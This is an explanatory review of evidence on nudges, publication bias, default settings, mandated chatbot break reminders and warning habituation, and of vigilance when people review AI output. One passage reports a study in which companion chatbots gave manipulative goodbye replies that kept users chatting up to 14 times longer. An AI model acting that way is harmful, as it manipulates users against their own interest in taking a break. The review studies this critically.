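The estimate of −0.01 came from a selection model. One part of the model describes the true effects, usually as a bell curve with some average and spread. The other part describes how the chance of publication depends on a result's direction and statistical significance. The analyst finds the average, spread and publication chances that make the published results most likely.

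Suppose the true effects of nudges average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and every study has a standard error of 0.2. The measured effects will also average zero, with a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 0.2²), or about 0.54. If researchers publish every positive result but only one in ten of the negative ones, 91% of the published results will be positive and their average will be 0.35. The published results will look like a bell curve with most of its left half missing. An analyst who assumes the full set of results forms a bell curve can work out that its centre is near zero and that most of the negative results went unpublished.

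Results close to the significance threshold can also suggest that some findings went unpublished. In studies with a standard error of 0.2, an effect has to reach about 0.39 to be significant. If many published effects are just above 0.39 and hardly any are just below it, researchers have probably left some of the smaller ones unpublished.

Maier and colleagues used a broader method that averages the estimates from several models, giving more weight to those that predicted the data better. Some are selection models. Others take the trend for smaller studies to report larger effects and extend it to estimate what a study with no sampling error would find.

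### Pasta portions and bedtime texts

*Meaningless Means #1* (Data Colada, 2022) argues that neither 0.43 nor zero is a meaningful average effect, because the studies have so little in common. It examines the largest and smallest effects among reminders and among food nudges.

The smallest reminder effect came from a study that labelled the vegetarian option "dish of the day" for Danish students. With the label, 4 of 37 students chose it, compared with 7 of 47 without, but the study did not assign individual students at random. The largest came from an experiment that sent teenagers texts reminding them to go to bed on time. The texts had no significant effect across all 46 teenagers, but had one among the 20 who were non-Hispanic white (d = 1.18). Mertens and colleagues asked for figures on the others, got no reply, and included only that subgroup.

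The largest food effect, d = 3.08, came from a cafeteria that served 50% more pasta on some days, and customers ate more. Barbara Rolls, one of the researchers, told Data Colada that the study involved no nudging. The figure is also misleadingly large because d is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation, which was unusually small because many customers finished their plates and so ate the same amount. For calories over the whole meal, d was about 0.80.

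To predict the effect of a new reminder, it helps to know what it says, who will get it and what it is meant to change. Data Colada argues that reading the best similar studies is more useful for this than any average effect across nudges. It also argues that an average of zero is implausible, because some nudges, such as defaults, clearly have large effects, and others would have to backfire badly enough to cancel them out.

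In Bayesian Spectacles' *Rejoinder*, Maier and colleagues agreed that pooling such different nudges is not best practice, but they had kept the original selection of studies to test the original conclusion. They also said they would now add "overall" to their title, since they had never shown that every nudge fails.

They defended the average because it improves the estimate for any single study. Most people would trust a restaurant with 4.7 stars from 200 ratings over one with 5 stars from two, because two perfect ratings could easily be luck. The bedtime result is like the second restaurant's rating. Combining it with the corrected average and spread for reminders reduces the estimate from 1.18 to 0.07. They used similar reasoning to calculate that only 21.5% of the nudges in the dataset have a true effect above 0.3.

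0.07 is surely a better guess than 1.18 for the next group of teenagers. But this method pulls an estimate towards the average of the studies the analyst put in the same category, which here includes menu labels. A team that plans to text its users should start from the results from other text reminders.

### Where are the nudges that backfired?

*What is the Effect of Nudging?*, Schimmack's September 2026 reanalysis on Replication Index, disputes the assumption that the true effects of nudges follow a bell curve centred near zero. About 91% of the effects in the Mertens data are positive. Under a bell curve centred near zero, almost half of all nudges would push people the wrong way, so the missing failures would have to be unpublished. But the same results could appear if few nudges backfire, most do almost nothing and a minority work well. The true effects would then have a long tail only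 on the positive side, and their average would be above zero. Schimmack argues that the published results alone cannot show which explanation is right.

He also calculated the average of the effects that go in the predicted direction. It is 0.44 or 0.26 under the two critical teams' own models, and 0.37 (confidence interval 0.14 to 0.60) under a method of his that does not assume a bell curve. He estimates that 72% of the significant positive results would be significant again if researchers repeated the studies exactly.

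These figures show that many of the published successes are probably real, but they are less useful for planning. A team about to launch a nudge doesn't know whether it will succeed, so it needs an average that includes the failures. The 72% is also a forecast, and Schimmack accepts that actual replications may succeed less often. When the SCORE teams repeated published studies from across the social sciences, about half succeeded.

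Preregistered studies partly avoid the dispute. *Generalizability of choice architecture interventions* (Szaszi, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports that a meta-analysis of preregistered nudge studies found an average effect of d = 0.23 before any correction for publication bias. Pooling more of the ordinary literature is less helpful. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) describes a meta-analysis of 14 earlier meta-analyses, covering about 30 million people, that still lacked the unpublished results. Its small positive average effect was no longer distinguishable from zero after correction for publication bias.

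### The full records of two nudge units

Governments have set up more than 200 teams, often called nudge units, to test nudges in public services. For *RCTs to Scale* (2022), DellaVigna and Linos obtained the complete trial records of two large American units, one working mainly with cities and the other with federal agencies. The records included trials that nobody had written up. A typical trial compared an existing letter or email with one that was simpler, more personal or mentioned what other people do, then measured how many people paid a bill, renewed a savings plan or got a vaccination. DellaVigna and Linos compared these trials with published ones, applying the same restrictions to both and leaving out defaults, which were rare in both groups.

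| | Published trials | Nudge units |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 26 | 126 |
| Separate nudges tested | 74 | 241 |
| Median number of people who got each nudge | 484 | 10,006 |
| Share who acted without a nudge | 26.0% | 17.3% |
| Average increase | 8.7 percentage points | 1.4 percentage points |
| Median increase | 4.1 percentage points | 0.5 percentage points |

An increase from 17.3% to 18.7% corresponds to a Cohen's d of about 0.05. Averaging the trials in log odds, where changes in rare behaviours count for more, gives an equivalent d of about 0.15. Both figures are far closer to the corrected averages for the Mertens data than to the uncorrected 0.43.

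The nudge units' records also help with Schimmack's question, because no failures are missing from them. Only about a quarter of the nudges had an effect below 0.06 points, and a few had very large effects. A bell curve fitted these results poorly. DellaVigna and Linos got a much better fit by assuming two groups of trials, with 78% in a group that averaged 0.35 points and the rest in a group that averaged 5.09. So among the nudges that governments tried, most did very little, some worked well and few clearly backfired. The published studies tested different nudges, so this doesn't prove that Schimmack is right about them, but it makes his explanation more believable. The average nudge probably has a positive effect, though a much smaller one than published results suggest.

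### Why published trials found six times as much

DellaVigna and Linos attribute about two thirds of the gap to publication bias. In nine of the published papers, the strongest result cleared the significance threshold by less than one standard error, while in only two did it fall short by less than one. From this and the rest of the data, they estimate that a trial with no significant result was a tenth as likely to be published as one with a significant result. Without that bias, the published average would have been about 3.9 points instead of 8.7. The estimate is rough because it rests on 26 trials.

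They found no such pattern when they looked at each result separately, probably because a paper that reports one success can also report its failures. This may help explain why Schimmack found no clear evidence in the Mertens data that significant results were more likely to be published.

Small samples made the bias worse. DellaVigna and Linos simulated what would have happened if the nudge units' trials had gone through the same filter as academic ones:

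| Simulated conditions for the nudge units' trials | Apparent average increase |
|---|---|
| All results available, large samples | 1.40 points |
| All results available, small samples | 1.39 points |
| Publication bias, large samples | 2.43 points |
| Publication bias, small samples | 3.35 points |

Most of the remaining gap seems to come from differences in the kind of nudge. Of the published nudges, 28% involved speaking to people in person, compared with less than 1% of those run by nudge units. The published nudges also more often redesigned the choice itself. Both features were associated with larger effects. Involving academics made no visible difference, since the federal trials with a professor on the team had an average effect of about 1 point.

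Data Colada's *Meaningless Means #2* also criticised the 8.7-point average for mixing unlike studies and including invalid ones. DellaVigna and Linos replied that these criticisms were "largely fair". The 1.4-point average is more reliable because it comes from a complete record of fairly similar letters, emails and postcards.

*Scaling Nudges* (2025) suggests two more reasons for the gap. Nudges tend to have less effect on people who had little motivation to begin with, and they look less effective when researchers measure the outcome broadly. For example, a message may persuade people to get vaccinated at one pharmacy instead of another, which raises that pharmacy's figures but not the total number of people vaccinated. A chatbot company could make the same mistake by counting clicks on a "check sources" button without finding out whether users had previously checked sources some other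 way.

Experts also expect too much. DellaVigna and Linos asked academics to predict the average effect of the nudge units' interventions, and the median guess was 4.0 percentage points. People who worked in nudge units guessed 1.95.

### Messages about climate and health

A newer meta-analysis, *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026), reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies that tried to get people to save energy, recycle or drive less without paying or compelling them. Most of the studies used information, comparisons with neighbours, appeals or pledges, and only 11 of the estimates were for what the dataset classes as nudges.

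The uncorrected average was a reduction in harmful behaviour of d = 0.093. After correction it was zero, and the data were 63.5 times more likely if the average effect was zero than if it was not. Almost all of this evidence for a zero effect comes from one model, which extends the trend from small studies to large ones. When Hardaker and colleagues used only selection models, the average was d = 0.064 and the evidence was inconclusive.

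Both analyses suggest that the average effect is small at most. Studies with more than 500 people per group, which should suffer less from publication bias, found an uncorrected average effect of 0.028. Detecting an effect that small takes at least 40,100 people. The 11 nudges had a larger corrected average effect, 0.17, but the interval included zero.

Messages about what other people do have worked no better in health. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* covers 89 studies, and the researchers found no effect after correcting for publication bias. So a company that wants people to use a smaller AI model when it is good enough should not expect much from telling them that most users already do. It could preselect the smaller model instead.

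### Defaults

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing, so unlike a message, it affects even people who read nothing about the choice.

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 studies of defaults in 2019 and found an average effect of d = 0.68. Publication bias may have inflated this figure, but according to Data Colada it could also have lowered it, if researchers don't study defaults when they already know the answer. In *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge*, making an action easier or harder had an average effect of 0.52, compared with about 0.20 for interventions aimed at attention or memory. This fits the idea that defaults work partly by saving effort.

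Even defaults do not work everywhere. According to the 2025 review by Szaszi and colleagues, 17% of the studies in a meta-analysis of defaults found no effect and 3.5% found the opposite of the intended effect. In another project, researchers tested the same default on 11 groups of participants and found a significant effect in ten, but the effect size (d) ranged from about 0.2 to 0.9.

One of the failures involved colonoscopies. Among people who had to book their own appointment, 63% attended. Attendance was 22% lower among people who received an appointment by post. A likely reason is that patients still had to turn up, and those who booked their own appointment had picked a date that suited them. Similarly, a company can use a default to turn on backups for its users, because they don't have to do anything, but it can't make an employee read a report carefully by putting an hour for it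 in the calendar.

### Automatic pension enrolment

The most influential evidence for defaults comes from 401(k) plans, which are American workplace pensions. Employees put part of their pay into an account, and many employers add a matching contribution. Under automatic enrolment, new employees contribute unless they opt out. Many plans also have automatic escalation, which raises the employee's contribution every year unless the employee objects.

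Early studies found that automatic enrolment greatly increased the share of employees who contributed to retirement plans. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) examined how much of the contributed money was still in the plans later. Three of the researchers, James Choi, David Laibson and John Beshears, had helped produce the earlier evidence. The study covered nine companies that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation of contributions, or both. It compared 62,430 employees hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before.

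The policies appeared to raise saving by an average of 2.6% of income when the team followed the early studies' approach, but the increase was 0.6% once the team accounted for what happened over the longer run. For someone who earns $50,000 a year, the estimate falls from $1,300 to $300. Automatic enrolment alone added 0.6% of income, and escalation alone added 0.2%.

Much of the difference disappeared because employees who had to enroll themselves caught up. A chart in NBER's *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* shows their participation rising from about 25% after one month to about 80% after 20 months. Choi and colleagues found that these employees also raised their contributions faster than automatically enrolled ones did.

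Many people also rejected escalation. In a larger group of 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the first automatic increase, and 29% accepted the third. An earlier study had estimated acceptance at about 85%, but for most of its plans the data ended before the first increase was due. People apparently did nothing when the company announced the increase, then opted out when it was about to reduce their take-home pay.

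The rest of the loss happened when people changed jobs. Employees who left early often forfeited part of the employer's contribution. People also withdrew 42% of the money in their accounts as cash when they left. The default most affected people with little desire to save, who may have been especially likely to spend the money once they could withdraw it.

Nine companies is a small sample, and the calculation assumes that people behave the same way in every later job. A larger share of people accepted escalation in a large set of plans run by the investment company Vanguard. When the team adjusted its figures to match that share, enrolment and escalation together added 1.1% of income. This is still well below the early figure, but a worthwhile gain for a policy that lets everyone opt out.

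A company that turns on a protective setting by default should check what share of users still have it on a year later, and compare that with the share among users who had to turn it on themselves. It should also measure the harm that the setting is meant to prevent. Choi and colleagues suggest carrying a high contribution rate over to a person's next job. Similarly, a user's protective settings in a coding agent should carry over to each new project, so the user doesn't have to choose them again.

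### What 1.4 percentage points means for a million users

Suppose a million people use a coding agent and 17.3% of them have turned on backups, the same share that acted without a nudge in the nudge units' trials. An email with the average effect of 1.4 percentage points would persuade another 14,000 people, for a total of 187,000, and would be well worth sending because it costs almost nothing. An email with the median effect of 0.5 points would persuade 5,000. The company has enough users to measure its email's effect in an experiment, which would need about 12,000 users in each group to detect the larger effect and about 91,000 to detect the smaller one.

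Suppose the company relies on those users to stop the agent from deleting files they need. Each user gets one request to delete such files, and 90% refuse. The other 100,000 lose their files. If clearer wording raises the refusal rate by 1.4 points, that number falls to 86,000. The actual drop may be smaller, because DellaVigna and Linos saw the largest effects where between 20% and 60% of people already did the right thing.

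Saving 14,000 people's files is well worth an afternoon's writing. But 86,000 people would still lose theirs, and if the company has promised that no more than one user in a thousand will lose files, its limit is 1,000. Even the inflated 8.7-point effect from the published trials would leave 13,000 losses. The company would do better to keep deleted files recoverable for 30 days, which would protect users who approved the request without reading it.

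## Do reminders and warnings in AI products change what users do?

AI products show the same short messages for months, unlike a letter about an unpaid bill, which arrives once or twice. For example, ChatGPT suggests a break during long sessions, some states require companion chatbots to say that they are not human, and many chatbots carry a permanent label such as "AI can make mistakes". The average effect of a nudge is a poor guide to the effect of these messages, because a reminder that works at first may stop working after many repetitions.

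### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs across repeated conversations. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must tell them that they are talking to AI. It must also remind them, at least every three hours in a continuing interaction, that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for $1,000 or their actual damages, whichever is greater.

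New York's rule, *§ 1702. Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025), covers adults too. It requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though not more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. The notice must say that the user is not communicating with a human, but it doesn't have to mention a break.

Other states have copied the three-hour interval, as MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* records:

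| States | Reminder for adults | Reminder for minors |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, Georgia, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island | Every three hours | Every three hours |
| California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon | No fixed interval | Every three hours |
| Connecticut, Washington | Every three hours | Every hour |

In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 1119, which replaces the state's break reminder requirement (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). From July 2027, operators that admit children must by default limit them to one hour per session and two hours per day, and only a parent can change those limits. Operators must still provide usage reminders and periodic AI notices, but the law sets no interval for them. According to *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026), the new law takes effect in January 2027, but most of its duties begin in July. The old requirement ends in January, so California will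 apparently have no break reminder requirement for the first half of 2027.

OpenAI added break reminders to ChatGPT voluntarily. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows a pop-up that tells users they have been chatting a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. The buttons read "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". The company did not say how long a session must last before the pop-up appears.

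A reminder triggered after three hours will miss most chatbot use. In a four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), even the heaviest user averaged 27.65 minutes a day. That person could have had a few very long evenings, and people chat for longer on companion apps. But a teenager who chats for 40 minutes six times a day may never see the reminder despite four hours of use. California's new daily limit would cover this pattern.

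### The evidence behind the rules

California's lawmakers had good evidence that some users had come to harm, but almost none that reminders would help. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025) describes lawsuits and news reports about teenagers who became attached to chatbots, two of whom harmed themselves, one fatally. It also cites surveys of people who use companion chatbots and a figure of about two hours of daily use for the average Character.AI user, but no test of a periodic reminder.

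The committee's own argument also weakens the case for the notice. Trade groups had objected that few people mistake a general-purpose chatbot for a human. The committee replied that the bill "is not about tricking users into thinking a chatbot is human" but about the harm that intense emotional relationships can cause. The notice gives no new information to users who already know they are talking to a machine.

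New York State Assembly member Alex Bores says in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* that people know a chatbot is AI but start to react to it as if it were human, and that an interruption disrupts this process. The governor's announcement, reposted by Flack Broadcasting as *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*, similarly presents the notice as a way to "interrupt extended use". This theory is plausible, but neither source includes a test of it. OpenAI's announcement also gives no data on the effects of its reminders.

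One of the cases the California committee described gives reason to doubt that reminders help, though a single case can't show that they never do. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The New York Times reported that he knew the chatbot was not a real person, and that a line always displayed above every chat said the characters' words were made up.

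### Why people stop noticing warnings

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated signal. Anthony Vance and colleagues have studied it in computer security, where a warning may appear hundreds of times before it matters. In a 2015 brain-imaging experiment, they found that activity in visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning.

In a longer study published in 2018, the group recorded participants' brain activity and eye movements as they viewed warnings on each day of a working week. Attention fell with repetition and recovered only partly overnight. In a separate three-week field experiment, people installed apps on their own phones and saw warnings about the permissions each app requested. They heeded these warnings less as the weeks went on, so the loss of attention also affected behaviour.

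Whether people heed a browser warning depends heavily on which warning they see. In 2013 Akhawe and Felt reported on more than 25 million warnings that users of Chrome and Firefox had seen in ordinary browsing. Users clicked through about a tenth of Firefox's warnings about malware and phishing, and about a quarter of Chrome's. For warnings about a site's security certificate, the figures were 33% in Firefox and 70% in Chrome. Certificate warnings often come from badly configured but harmless sites, so people learn to ignore them. By default, Firefox remembered that a user had accepted a site, while Chrome repeated the warning, which may explain part of the gap between the browsers' certificate figures.

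Most people turned back when the warning was rare, blocked the page and usually indicated a real problem.

### Medication alerts in hospitals

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drugs that interact. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. An override is not necessarily a mistake, though people often cite such figures as proof of habituation. A 2014 study of outpatient prescribing by Nanji and colleagues found that doctors overrode 53% of alerts, and that about 53% of the overrides the researchers reviewed were appropriate. On those figures, doctors would rightly dismiss 28 of every 100 alerts and wrongly dismiss 25.

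Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied what drives the overrides among 112 primary care clinicians. For each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient. However, the researchers found no sign that clinicians responded less to a newly introduced alert over time. At least in this clinic network, the problem seems to have been too many uninformative alerts at once, which is easier to fix than an inevitable decline in attention.

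### What slows habituation

Sending fewer alerts is the most obvious remedy, and Ancker's results support it, although they are correlational. In 2009, Paterno and colleagues compared two hospitals that used the same information about drug interactions. One showed every alert in the same way, while the other sorted alerts by severity and interrupted doctors only for the more serious ones. Doctors accepted 29% of moderately severe alerts at the hospital that sorted them, compared with 10% at the other. For the most severe alerts, the rates were 100% and 34%, but doctors at the hospital that sorted alerts could not proceed without accepting these.

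Varying a warning's appearance also helps, provided the warning is useful. In the 2018 experiments by Vance's group, people's attention fell less when warnings varied in features such as colour or layout. In the field experiment, people who saw varied warnings still heeded most of them after three weeks. This randomised evidence is promising, but it would be safer to rely on once independent teams had repeated it.

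Alerts should usually be right. In a 1995 laboratory study by Bliss and colleagues, people worked on a task while hearing alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About nine in ten participants roughly matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. Ignoring some alarms when many are false is a reasonable way to save effort, and participants did not have to be tired or bored to do it.

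A permanent "AI can make mistakes" label is a weak warning because it appears with every answer, always looks the same, and does not help users find the mistakes. If 5% of a chatbot's answers are wrong, the label gives users no reason to suspect any one answer more than another.

Now suppose the chatbot expresses doubt about 20% of its answers, and that 20% of those are wrong, compared with 1.25% of the rest. The overall error rate is still 5%, but a user who checks only the doubtful answers can find four fifths of the errors with one fifth of the work.

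### Tests of labels and uncertainty wording

In 2025, Bo, Wan and Anderson tested a disclaimer directly in an online experiment with 400 people. Participants answered logic questions from a law school admissions test or estimated quantities in pictures, first alone and then again after receiving advice from an AI system. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, while others saw advice with uncertain passages highlighted or advice that did not state the answer outright. These changes reduced people's reliance on wrong advice but generally did not make them better at judging when to rely on the AI, and people who become warier of all advice also reject some that is correct.

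Wording that expresses doubt about a specific answer has done somewhat better. In a 2024 preregistered experiment, Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Phrases like these help only if the system uses them more when it is more likely to be wrong.

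Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people overestimated the accuracy of AI answers, but did so less when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. However, they measured how likely people thought an answer was to be correct, and someone who doubts an answer may still use it without checking.

Labels that say an AI wrote a message can also change who people think wrote it without making the message much less persuasive. In a 2025 experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. Some were told that an AI had written the message, some were told that a human expert had, and some were told nothing about the author. Most people believed the label they saw, but the messages were about equally persuasive in all three groups. The experiment did not involve a companion chatbot or a long conversation, so it is only indirect evidence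 about the New York notice. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that people discount what they read once they know an AI wrote it.

### Do break reminders shorten sessions?

No published randomised trial appears to have tested a break reminder in a chatbot or an AI notice repeated every three hours. The closest evidence comes from other products.

TikTok introduced a prompt that asked teenagers for a passcode to continue after 60 minutes of use. In the company's tests, average use fell from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107, according to internal documents that NPR reported on in 2024. That is a 1.4% reduction, compared with 16% when adults set their own limits in the phone experiment.

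In 2014 Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths reported on an online casino that began to show slot machine players a pop-up after 1,000 games in a row. Before the change, 5 of the 4,220 sessions that reached 1,000 games ended there. Afterwards, 45 of 4,205 did. Assuming nothing else changed, the pop-up made players about nine times as likely to stop. Even so, 99% carried on. A later version told players that few people play 1,000 games in a row and mentioned common false beliefs about gambling. It doubled the share who stopped, from 0.67% with a plain message to 1.39%, but more than 98% still carried on.

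Staying away from chatbots may matter more than being told to take a break. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned some users of AI assistants to abstain from them. As its title states, those who abstained became less lonely and socialised more. But the experiment tested abstaining, and a reminder that users dismiss with one tap would not produce the same result.

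A companion chatbot can also counteract its own break reminders. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), 1,160 American adults talked to a companion chatbot for 5 or 15 minutes and then said goodbye. The chatbot either said goodbye neutrally or hinted that the user would miss something by leaving. Across the paper's experiments, manipulative replies increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. An operator could therefore comply with a break reminder law while its chatbot persuaded users not to take the break. California's new law requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks.

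### The case for cheap reminders

Like the email about backups, a reminder costs almost nothing to show, so it could be worth including even if it ended only an extra 1% of long sessions. Some of the people it stopped would have lost track of time and would be glad of the reminder. Most people would also rarely see a three-hour reminder, so it should cause less habituation than a permanent label.

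Notices can be worth having even if they don't change behaviour. People are entitled to know whether they are talking to a machine, and a child may be less sure of this than an adult. A break reminder shown to all users would also not require the company to verify anyone's age. California's new time limits will make age verification much more important.

This is a good reason to include reminders in a product, but not to rely on them to protect someone in serious trouble. The people most attached to a chatbot are probably among the least likely to stop in response to a pop-up.

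### Can reminders do harm?

A weak measure, such as a reminder, may displace a stronger one. An early version of California's SB 243, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 243 (Padilla)* (2025), would have required outside audits and made operators take steps to stop chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use. The final law dropped both requirements but kept the three-hour reminder. When the governor vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's chatbots, he listed SB 243's periodic reminders among the protections already in place, according to a later California Legislature analysis.

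This does not prove that the reminders caused the veto. The governor's main objection was that AB 1064 was so broad that it might amount to a ban on minors using these products (quoted in Senate Judiciary Committee, *SB 300 (Padilla)*, 2026). Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, blamed lobbying by technology companies (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). Within a year, California had also passed time limits and audits, with OpenAI's support (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, 2026). New York followed its notice with a ban on a dozen "unsafe" features for minors (Levy, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, 2026). In both states, the reminder delayed stronger rules by about a year at most, if at all.

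Some experimental evidence supports the general worry, though. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein reported in 2019 that people were less willing to support a carbon tax when they could also choose a nudge towards green energy. The effect shrank when people learned how little the nudge would achieve. Before they vote, lawmakers could state the expected effect of a reminder next to that of a time limit.

Reminders may also hurt some of the people they are meant to protect. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argued in 2026 that a lonely person may confide in a chatbot because it is not human, and that repeated reminders could make them feel more alone. The concern is reasonable, but no trial seems to have tested it. It matters most when someone is in distress, because a reminder that interrupts them as they confide could end the conversation before the chatbot offers a crisis line.

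Stronger measures also carry risks. In a randomised trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues tested an alert that nearly blocked doctors from ordering two drugs that interact dangerously when taken together. Doctors dropped the order 57% of the time, compared with 14% in the control group. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the alert had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A strict time limit on a chatbot could similarly cut off a teenager who is asking for help.

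A chatbot company could answer much of this question by randomly varying whether and when its users see a reminder. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% in the share of people who stop chatting would take about 2,300 people in each group. The company should also check whether those who stop come back ten minutes later, and whether the reminder makes isolated users feel worse.

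## Does attention fade during monitoring, and are rare errors missed?

Errors may be rare in the AI output that a person reviews, and two effects make them easy to miss. In the vigilance decrement, people detect fewer targets the longer they monitor. In the prevalence effect, people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This can happen even when a reviewer has just started. A break may restore attention, but errors will be just as rare afterward, so the prevalence effect can remain.

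### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

In Mackworth's clock test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular steps. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and they had to report it. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Academies book about military crews. In later experiments by other researchers, the decline was usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

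*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of this research. Many laboratories have found the decline in detection, for both sounds and sights. In one experiment, both jumping spiders and people detected fewer and fewer targets over about 12 minutes. Most of this work predates preregistration, but publication bias is unlikely to explain such a widespread pattern. Researchers disagree much more about what changes in the observer when detections fall.

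### Two reasons for the same drop

Suppose a bank employee checks 1,000 loan recommendations from an AI system in the morning, and 100 of them are wrong. The employee flags 85 of the wrong ones, a hit rate of 85%. The employee also flags 45 of the 900 correct ones, a false alarm rate of 5%. In the afternoon, with another 1,000 recommendations of the same kind, the hit rate drops to 70%.

Signal detection theory offers two explanations. It assumes that every recommendation arouses some degree of suspicion. Wrong ones arouse more on average, but the bell curves for wrong and good recommendations overlap, so the employee can't separate them perfectly. Sensitivity is how well the employee can tell them apart, measured as the distance between the two averages in standard deviations:

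d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve. In the morning, d′ is 1.04 − (−1.64), or 2.68. The criterion is how suspicious a recommendation must seem before the employee flags it. The table gives it as a distance from the average good recommendation.

| | Wrong ones flagged, out of 100 | Good ones flagged, out of 900 | Sensitivity (d′) | Cutoff |
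|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 85 | 45 | 2.68 | 1.64 |
| Afternoon, if sensitivity fell | 70 | 45 | 2.17 | 1.64 |
| Afternoon, if the criterion became stricter | 70 | 14 | 2.68 | 2.16 |

The hit rate is 70% in both afternoons, so the bank has to compare false alarms to tell them apart. An employee who has lost sensitivity is worse at distinguishing errors from correct cases, and needs a rest or clearer information. One who has a stricter criterion can still distinguish them as well as before but lets more doubtful cases through, and could catch more errors by flagging more of those cases.

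### Which of the two changes?

In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal during monitoring but lost no sensitivity, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that sensitivity fell. An experiment Parasuraman reported in 1979 helped to reconcile these findings. Hits and false alarms both declined in all four of his conditions, but sensitivity fell only when sounds came quickly, at 30 a minute, and people had to compare each one with a remembered standard.

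See and colleagues then pooled 138 experimental conditions in 1995 and found that sensitivity usually fell. Their average effect was 0.73, but they calculated it differently from an ordinary Cohen's d, so it isn't comparable with the effects for ego depletion or nudges.

Part of that loss may be an artefact of how few false alarms most people raise in these experiments. Someone who raises two in the first half of a session can only drop to zero in the second, however strict they become, while their hits can keep falling. The result looks like the second row of the table even if only their criterion has changed.

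Thomson, Besner and Smilek tested this in 2016 by asking people to spot words for four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional words for other animals, which produced more false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to these lures, people's criterion still became stricter, but their sensitivity no longer fell. Luna and colleagues similarly found an apparent loss of sensitivity only among people whose false alarm rate was close to zero from the start.

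Klein and Feltmate accept that floor effects can create a false loss of sensitivity, but they don't think this shows that sensitivity never falls. McCarley and Yamani used a method that avoids the problem and found a real loss of sensitivity, along with a stricter criterion and more lapses, in which people failed to respond. Another team applied the same method to a large earlier dataset and no longer found evidence of lost sensitivity, but did find evidence of lapses. The stricter criterion is therefore the most reliable part of the vigilance decrement, while sensitivity loss and lapses probably depend on the task.

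The stricter criterion may come mostly from learning how rare targets are, rather than from tiredness. Craig proposed in 1978 that people begin a session expecting too many targets, then report fewer as they learn the true rate. His analysis of 30 published studies supported this. A new reviewer who flags less and less in the first hour may simply be learning how rarely the AI system makes errors.

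### Breaks, feedback and pep talks

Mackworth found that a half-hour break, a telephone call in the middle of the watch, or feedback on how well people were doing could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a 1958 experiment by Jenkins, 30-second interruptions every five minutes also made the decline much smaller. According to Noyes's short history of the field, Mackworth also got better results with shorter working periods and, in the short term, with amphetamines.

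A banner with the text "Please review carefully" is similar to Mackworth's pep talk, and there is little reason to expect it to work better. Short interruptions take little time and are easy to schedule. Feedback is harder to provide because a bank can't tell a reviewer about a missed error that nobody has noticed.

### Airport screeners

Baggage screening is a better model than Mackworth's clock for most review of AI output, because a loan recommendation or a block of code stays available until the reviewer responds. A bag similarly stays on the X-ray screen until the screener decides, or at least for several seconds. A double jump on Mackworth's clock lasts only a moment, so an observer who looks away misses it.

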